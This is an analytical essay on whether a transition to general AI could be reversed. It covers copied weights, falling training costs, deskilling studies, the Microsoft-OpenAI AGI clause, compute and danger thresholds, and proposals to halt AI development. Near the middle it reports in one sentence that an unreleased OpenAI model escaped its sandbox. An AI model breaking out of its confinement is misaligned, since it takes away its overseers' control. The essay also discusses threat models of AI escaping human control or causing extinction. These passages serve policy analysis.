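Deleting a model works only if nobody has kept a copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on an ordinary external hard drive. If a thousand people had copies and each independently had a 99% chance of deleting theirs, the probability that every copy would disappear would be about 0.004%. In 2023, Meta gave selected researchers access to the parameters of its LLaMA models, and somebody posted them publicly within about a week. A person with a copy can run it without knowing how the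 developer trained the model, though running a leading model takes much more hardware than storing it.

If every copy disappeared, developers could train another model. *Attention Is All You Need* made the transformer design public in 2017. Matching an older model also gets cheaper over time. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimates that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. By early 2026, his published code could train a model of similar ability for under $100.

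Those figures imply that the cost fell about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $13 million in five years. At the 4.5-fold rate implied by Genewein and colleagues' estimates for hardware and algorithms, it would cost about $540,000. The transition would therefore show a form of hysteresis, in that cutting compute back to the level at which general AI first appeared would not prevent developers from building it again, because they would have learned to do it with less. A government that limited compute would have to keep lowering the limit as long as research continued.

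Some knowledge disappears when people stop using it. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons could be partly "uninvented", because designing them depends on judgement that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. The United States later lost the ability to make a warhead material code-named Fogbank, because few records of the process existed and most of the experts had retired or left. Training leading AI models also takes unwritten experience, but surviving models could replace some of it, since AI already writes most of Anthropic's code.

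People have also deliberately given up or restrained technologies they knew how to use.

| Technology | What people gave up | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa's nuclear weapons | Six bombs, which the government dismantled around 1990 | The enriched uranium and much of the expertise |
| Biological weapons | Openly acknowledged programmes, under a treaty in force since 1975 | A large secret programme in the Soviet Union |
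| CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Nearly all production, under a 1987 treaty | Some illegal production, which scientists noticed from air measurements in 2018 |
| Supersonic airliners | Passenger flights, after Concorde retired in 2003 | The designs and military supersonic aircraft |

In each case, people gave up making or using something without losing the knowledge behind it. Several conditions that helped are missing for AI. Industry had substitutes for CFCs, and illegal CFC production leaves traces in the air, whereas copying a model leaves no such trace. Leading AI models also have many more customers than Concorde had. Restraint looks more practical in training new leading models than in using existing ones, because training needs data centres that are expensive and use too much electricity to hide easily.

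### Ending reliance on AI

A society can also depend on a technology so heavily that it cannot easily stop using it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how this happens to people who supervise automatic machinery, such as the controls of a chemical plant. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator's skills fade from lack of practice, but she has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than routine work did. A more reliable machine gives her even less practice, so she may need more training.

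Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automatic system have usually done the work by hand, but their successors will not have that experience. A system can therefore seem safe for years because its first supervisors have skills that nobody is replacing.

*事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), an essay on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, applies her argument to AI and describes two thresholds. The first is reached when machines can replace people, and the second when people can no longer take over from the machines. A company might keep staff in reserve to back up an AI that is right 80% of the time, but not one that is right 99.99% of the time. Banks and hospitals could therefore pass the second threshold with a system that never met any definition of AGI.

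Prices alone can produce hysteresis in reliance on AI. Suppose a firm pays people $100 for a piece of work. Switching to AI adds the equivalent of $20 per piece, and switching back would add $40 for hiring and training. The firm adopts AI when the price of AI falls below $80 per piece and gives it up only when that price rises above $140. At $110, a firm that has never used AI keeps employing people, while one that adopted it last year keeps using it. The economist Avinash Dixit showed in 1989 that uncertainty about future prices widens this kind of gap, because firms put off paying either switching cost. If people's skills also fade, the cost of switching back rises every year.

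The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those still done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

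Loss of skill is a plausible explanation, but the study can't establish it because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The total number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before AI was introduced, which suggests that something besides lost skill changed. The study didn't test whether detection would recover if the doctors stopped using AI, so it can't show how reversible the decline was.

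Randomised experiments provide stronger evidence about people who are still learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those who practised maths with an ordinary one did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the harm. At Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others.

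These experiments concern skills that people never acquired, which may be harder to restore than skills they have let fade. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand reasonably well, but they often struggled with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. People who once learned a skill can take a refresher course. If a whole generation trains with AI, a profession may run out of people who can teach others to do the work without it.

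So far, some employers have been able to reverse their decision to replace staff with AI. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Gary Marcus on what he calls the "Klarna Effect", in which companies boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehire people. Companies can do this while trained people are still looking for work.

### An event horizon that nobody notices

Some AI leaders think the world has already passed a point of no return. Sam Altman wrote in June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon" (Fortune, 2025). *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) quotes him as saying in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". The singularity is the supposed point beyond which people can no longer keep up with AI that improves itself. *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026) reports that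 many builders of leading models increasingly share this belief, but that daily life could take far longer to change.

In August 2026, The Week quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom comparing the singularity to crossing an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole that nothing inside can escape. A traveller who crosses it is permanently cut off from the rest of the universe, but everything still seems the same to her. Bostrom thought it might be impossible to know exactly when the world had crossed into the singularity. He saw only the "first stirrings" of AI that improves itself, and noted that current systems still cannot keep learning as they work.

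A traveller crossing the horizon of a very large black hole would feel no jolt and could not detect the boundary with any measurement made nearby. The boundary's position also depends on matter that falls in later and makes the black hole larger, so she could already be inside because of something that has yet to happen. Similarly, whether a society can still give up AI may depend on later choices, such as whether its universities keep teaching people to work without it. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, expects people to recognise the singularity only in hindsight, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. He warns that someone anywhere on an exponential curve sees a steep rise ahead and a flat stretch behind, so feeling that you are at a turning point is poor evidence that you are.

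The technology executive Robert Szczerba answered such claims by saying there is no evidence that machines have entered a runaway cycle beyond human control or that the world has passed a point of no return. This is a fair answer to anyone who says the crossing has definitely happened. It is weaker against Bostrom, because a crossing that nobody could notice would leave no evidence at the time, though Bostrom's comparison is not evidence of a crossing either.

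Marcus says that people can still "perfectly well shut this stuff off" and that greed is the main reason they don't. The withdrawal of Fable 5 supports him on the narrow point that a developer can quickly switch off a model it controls. But this was an easy test, because the model had been public for only three days and customers could use others. A harder test would be for a hospital or a bank to work without AI for a week every year and measure how well it did. Even the technical ability to shut AI down would be of little use if greed reliably stopped everyone from doing it.

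How sharp a change is does not determine whether people can reverse it. An event horizon, for example, is an exact boundary that a traveller crosses smoothly but can't cross back. In AI, some sharp changes can be reversed and others can't, and the same is true of gradual changes.

| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | A rise in a model's score after a change of harness | The public release of a model's parameters |
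| Gradual | A company's adoption of AI while experienced staff remain | The retirement of everyone who can do the work without AI |

In physics, hysteresis is common in first-order transitions but usually absent from continuous ones. Evidence of a first-order transition in AI would therefore be a reason to look for hysteresis in the systems themselves. Reliance on AI can show hysteresis without such a transition, because the cost of switching back is enough to cause it even if the price of AI falls smoothly.

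## How laws, contracts and safety policies draw lines

Legislators often put an exact cutoff on something that changes gradually. Driving gets worse with every drink, but the legal limit in Scotland is 50 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. The limit works because police can measure it, and because drivers just above and just below it are about equally dangerous, so a small error does little harm. Legislators can also change it, and in 2014 they lowered it from 80. The age of majority has the same advantages. A birth certificate shows whether someone is an adult, someone who is mature at seventeen waits only a year, and Britain lowered the age from 21 to 18 in 1970.

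A cutoff for AI can be just as exact even if the boundary of AGI is fuzzy. It works well if people can measure the chosen quantity, tolerate mistakes near the line, and move the line when it proves to be in the wrong place. One of the largest partnerships in the industry used AGI itself as a cutoff for almost seven years, and that cutoff met none of these conditions well.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

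When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. Their contract became public only as an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI much as OpenAI's charter does, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

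Microsoft would have lost important rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI attained AGI. According to OpenAI's account of its structure, quoted in Fortune (2024), its board would determine when it had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system. VentureBeat noted that this left the decision to six people. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explains that Microsoft could have kept using existing models but risked losing access to later ones. Microsoft also could not use OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own. OpenAI would therefore have benefited from its own decision that AGI had arrived.

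"Most economically valuable work" is hard to measure, and the companies later used profit instead. According to a report by The Information, cited in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. But profit is a poor measure of generality. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, while a very general system might earn little if competitors sold equally good ones cheaply. The test also required only the ability to generate the profits, so the companies could have argued about it long before OpenAI earned the money.

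On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms under which OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). The companies amended the terms again six months later. The table compares what each announcement covered.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
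| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI's models for other developers | Until AGI | OpenAI can use any cloud provider |

The panel ended OpenAI's sole authority to declare AGI but didn't provide a way to measure it. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* objected that the companies had not disclosed the panel's members, its criteria or even how they defined AGI. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave no definition or timeline in a joint podcast. Large sums depended on the panel's decision. If OpenAI earned $50 billion a year and owed Microsoft a fifth of it, for example, each year the panel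 delayed recognising AGI would cost OpenAI $10 billion.

The October terms did use a measurable quantity, compute, in one case. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared it, Microsoft's models would be subject to compute thresholds set well above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time.

In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement that made OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The payments are capped at $38 billion, according to a report cited in Outlook Business' *OpenAI-Microsoft Deal Gets $38 Bn Revenue Cap Amid IPO Talks*. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison infers that the AGI clause no longer applies, which seems right, since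 it would have little effect now that the agreement uses fixed dates.

For any definition of AGI, Aguilera Briones proposes asking who wrote it, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders verify the result and who can revise it. Under the original clause, OpenAI both benefited from the definition and certified that a system met it, with no outside check. The panel would have provided that check. Fixed dates, such as the end of 2030, make these questions unnecessary because nobody disputes when they arrive. If the October terms had still applied in September 2026, when OpenAI's president said he believed AGI had arrived, his remark could have started a dispute worth billions of dollars.

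Fixed dates work well in a contract that divides money, because the parties can agree on a date without agreeing on what counts as AGI. But they work poorly in safety rules, because the danger depends on what developers have built rather than on the date.

### Lines drawn by computing power

Legislators have mostly drawn the line by training compute. A developer can estimate it before training begins and count it afterwards, and people can use it without agreeing on what intelligence is.

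| Law | Line, in training operations | Further condition | Examples of duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | None | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | The fullest duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
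| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |

The EU law also draws a line between narrow and general AI, far below AGI. It defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because this wording is as vague as most definitions of AGI, the Commission issued guidelines in 2025 that set an indicative threshold of 10²³ operations for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. A model above that threshold that can only transcribe speech still does not count as general-purpose. European regulators can therefore apply a workable distinction between narrow and general AI without settling what AGI is.

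The EU's compute thresholds are only a first step in deciding how to regulate a model. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ operations can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and it can change the threshold. In California, a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. These procedures make errors near a threshold tolerable, as a right of appeal does in other areas of law.

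Compute is still only a stand-in for capability, and the relation between the two keeps changing. Genewein and colleagues use a rate at which better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years, so a fixed compute threshold would miss increasingly capable models. As chips get cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models would also cross it. Training compute also doesn't reflect gains made after training, such as GPT-6 Astra's much higher score on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness.

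### Lines drawn by danger

AI companies' safety policies use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which certain safeguards become compulsory. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyberattacks. A model at the "High" level removes important obstacles to attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. A model at the "Critical" level can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development. In September 2026 it placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level, the first of its models to reach it.

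Anthropic has two thresholds for AI help with chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon. CB-2 covers help with new kinds, which could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

Neither company makes these safeguards depend on AGI, and there are good reasons not to. Testers can ask a model to break into a well-defended practice network, but they have no comparable test for "most cognitive tasks". Engineers can also design safeguards around a specific danger, by training a classifier to block questions about pathogens or limiting who may use a model's hacking skills. If they learned only that a model was an AGI, they would not know what to block. And a danger can appear before generality or after it. Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level while researchers still disagreed about whether it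 was an AGI. A system that only matched the median adult on most tasks would be no help in designing a virus, because the median adult cannot design one.

Specific thresholds can be vague too. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed CB-2. Someone else could look at the same tests and disagree. Companies handle some of these cases by acting before they are sure that a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed an earlier version of the first threshold. OpenAI took a similar approach to Astra in August 2026, before reaching a conclusion.

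This rule moves the working line down to the start of the grey area. That lower edge is also fuzzy, but a mistake there usually means adding unnecessary safeguards, which does much less harm than leaving out necessary ones.

Capability thresholds are weak on Aguilera Briones's questions about authority, because the company that writes a threshold generally also runs the tests, interprets the results and can change the policy. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Company thresholds share this weakness with the original AGI clause, although outside evaluators can help.

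Testers must also examine the system that people will use. In August 2026, according to an essay in Huxiu, OpenAI found that some of its safety tests of GPT-Live had used a different back-end configuration from the released product. When it repeated them, some results changed by a statistically significant amount, although the model had the same name. The essay concludes that regulators should assess the whole system, including its memory, tools and permissions.

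### "AGI is not a milestone"

In their May 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AGI as a trigger of any kind. They call treating it as a milestone for transformative AI "seductive but misguided" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

Narayanan and Kapoor begin with the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons. An atomic bomb was a sensible milestone because its explosion would prove that the project had succeeded, and because the weapon changed the war and world politics at once. Unlike many people, Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AGI to be as obvious or to have such immediate effects, because they see no level of capability with special significance. If a company declared that it had built AGI, they say, businesses and policymakers would have no new reason to act.

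Their main economic argument is that new technology spreads slowly. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to change the economy after the main technical advances, because companies had to develop useful products, train staff and reorganise their work. Even in the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year and was extraordinary because it lasted so long. Workers also move to tasks that machines cannot yet do, so a system that outperforms people at today's valuable work may not do so once that work changes.

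In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan adds that AI must learn to handle unusual cases partly by doing real tasks inside organisations, which limits how fast it can spread. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, asks in reply whether better models could transfer what they learn from fields where data is easy to collect. Results from 2026 give both some support. Models learned to play the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 efficiently, but the best of them still fell short of an employee's standard on Epoch AI's real tasks.

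The essay also separates capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to affect the world and depends partly on the access and authority people give it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the idea of a critical point in AI development beyond which people could no longer stay in control. The same distinction explains why they think people can recognise AGI only in retrospect. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but they have to define it by a system's properties. Nobody can know on the day of a system's release whether its properties will lead to large effects, because that depends on how people later use it.

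The argument is strong against using AGI as an economic trigger, and the Microsoft contract supports it. It is weaker for systems that can gain unauthorised access, because slow adoption offers less protection against an attack than against sudden unemployment. A model that can break into computers may turn capability into power without waiting for companies to reorganise, and an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox in 2026.

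If people can identify AGI only years after it arrives, any rule triggered by that identification will take effect too late to prevent harm. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policy should not depend on AGI. Someone who fears a dangerous transition could accept their premise that AGI can be recognized only in retrospect and conclude that limits must start earlier.

### Stopping before generality

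Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, makes such a case in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He worries most about systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A system that lacks one of these can be a powerful tool that people still control. For example, a program that predicts protein structures may far exceed human ability but has little generality or autonomy. Aguirre wants governments to prevent the full combination, at least until people know how to control it.

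All three properties come in degrees, so Aguirre also proposes measurable limits. He would cap training a model at 10²⁷ operations and running one at 10²⁰ operations per second, and would impose strict liability for the most dangerous systems. A developer would have to stop at his training cap, which is only ten times the level at which the Californian law starts requiring developers to publish documents and report incidents.

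Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would stop much sooner. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone, and that nobody can calculate how much computing power would be enough to produce it. They therefore want an international agreement to set a very low limit, and suggest that nobody should have more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also ban research into more efficient methods, because each improvement would make a fixed limit on chips less effective.

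Both proposals address the problem of late recognition by setting the limit where systems are still clearly below the dangerous level. As a result, people would give up useful systems that might have been safe. Enforcement would also be difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor note that hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies, so knowledge spreads quickly between countries. Limiting chips depends less on secrecy than limiting knowledge does, but it requires most countries with chips to take part.

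The two camps disagree most about whether a critical point exists and how bad crossing it would be. A halt would give up large benefits for nothing if no level of capability threatens human control. But if such a level exists and crossing it would be fatal, a company cannot find it by trial and error.

### A critical point that nobody can locate

A simple calculation shows what uncertainty about the location implies. Imagine a scale of capability from 0 to 100 with one critical point, equally likely to be anywhere on it. Developers have reached 60 without meeting the point, so it must lie somewhere in the remaining 40 units. A step of 10 covers a quarter of them, so it has a 25% chance of crossing. In general, a step of size s from a safe position x has probability

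s / (100 − x).

On these assumptions, a good safety record isn't reassuring, because the risk rises after each safe step. If the step to 70 is safe, the next step of 10 has a 33% chance of crossing the line. If that step is also safe, the one after it has a 50% chance.

Smaller steps don't reduce the risk by themselves. Ten steps of 1 would cross with probability 1/40 on the first, 1/39 on the second if the first was safe, and so on. The probability that all ten are safe is

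(39/40) × (38/39) × … × (30/31) = 30/40,

so the developers still have a 25% chance of crossing the critical point by the time they reach 70.

Small steps help if developers notice a crossing and can undo it. Suppose they can undo one only if they are no more than 1 unit past the critical point. With a single step of 10 units, they would end up more than 1 unit past nine tenths of the possible critical points, so the chance of an irreversible crossing is 22.5% even if they notice immediately. With ten steps of 1 unit and a perfect test after each, the chance is zero. If the test detects only 80% of crossings, and a missed crossing soon becomes irreversible, the chance is 5%. If a crossing can never be undone, as with the public release of a model's parameters, the chance stays at 25% however small the steps are.

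The calculation also assumes that a critical point exists. Someone more sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor might have started with a 50% chance that there was none. Reaching 60 safely would raise that to 71%, because a safe record is more likely if there is no critical point. The chance that the next step of 10 crosses one would then be only about 7%.

Whether the step is worth taking depends on how the loss from crossing the line compares with the gain from a safe step. If the chance of crossing is 25%, the expected result is positive only if the loss is less than three times the gain. At 7%, the loss can be up to thirteen times the gain. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the loss to be human extinction, and on that assumption even a far smaller probability could justify stopping.

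### What each answer implies for policy

If the boundary of AGI is sharp and people know where it is, legislators can attach duties directly to it. If it is sharp but nobody can locate it, as epistemicists claim, a legislator who thought something important depended on it would choose a measurable cutoff far enough below it to allow for error. But if the boundary is sharp only because of how people use the word "AGI", it has no special connection with danger, and the cutoff should depend on the danger itself.

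If the boundary is a fuzzy region where abilities and risks grow gradually, duties should grow gradually too. Income tax often works this way. Someone who earns one pound over the threshold for a higher rate pays that rate only on that pound. But if a company had to spend $100 million on safeguards once its model scored 50 on some scale, it might spend almost that much to keep the score at 49. Splitting the requirement into five $20 million steps at different scores would weaken this incentive at each step and make misclassifying a model less serious.

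Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend graded rules of this kind for AI agents. They adapt the car industry's six levels of driving automation and argue that an agent that only follows a fixed series of steps may need little oversight, while one that acts independently may need strict safety checks and monitoring. Treating them alike would create unnecessary barriers for the first or leave dangerous gaps in the oversight of the second.

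Graded duties are a poor defence against a phase change, because a system could go from the lowest level to the highest between two tests. Regulators would do better to limit the control parameter before it reaches the critical value. The International Atomic Energy Agency already takes this preventive approach with plutonium. It tracks the material and treats 8 kilograms as enough that it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. For AI, regulators would also want small increases in the control parameter, frequent tests and a tested way to reverse the change, which might require lowering the parameter below the value that triggered it (hysteresis).

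They would also need to know which quantity to limit, and it might not be compute. Huxiu suggests that a phase change could come from connections and permissions. A developer might link a model to email, then to a customer database, then to a payment system, until it could complete jobs that it could previously only start. The essay compares this to a network in which scattered clusters join up. In a large random network, a cluster containing a sizeable share of the points appears only once the points average more than one link each. The same arithmetic applies to Turing's chains of ideas. Nobody has shown that AI systems behave like random networks, but a regulator who relied only on training compute would miss such a change.

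A government that does not know whether the boundary is a sharp line, a fuzzy region or a phase change can still make each rule only as strict as its trigger justifies. Compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, so it suits light duties such as notification and testing. Evidence of a specific dangerous ability can justify heavier ones, such as restricting access or stopping development. If passing a critical point might be irreversible, though, the government cannot wait for that evidence and has to decide how much progress to give up to avoid a crossing that may never happen.
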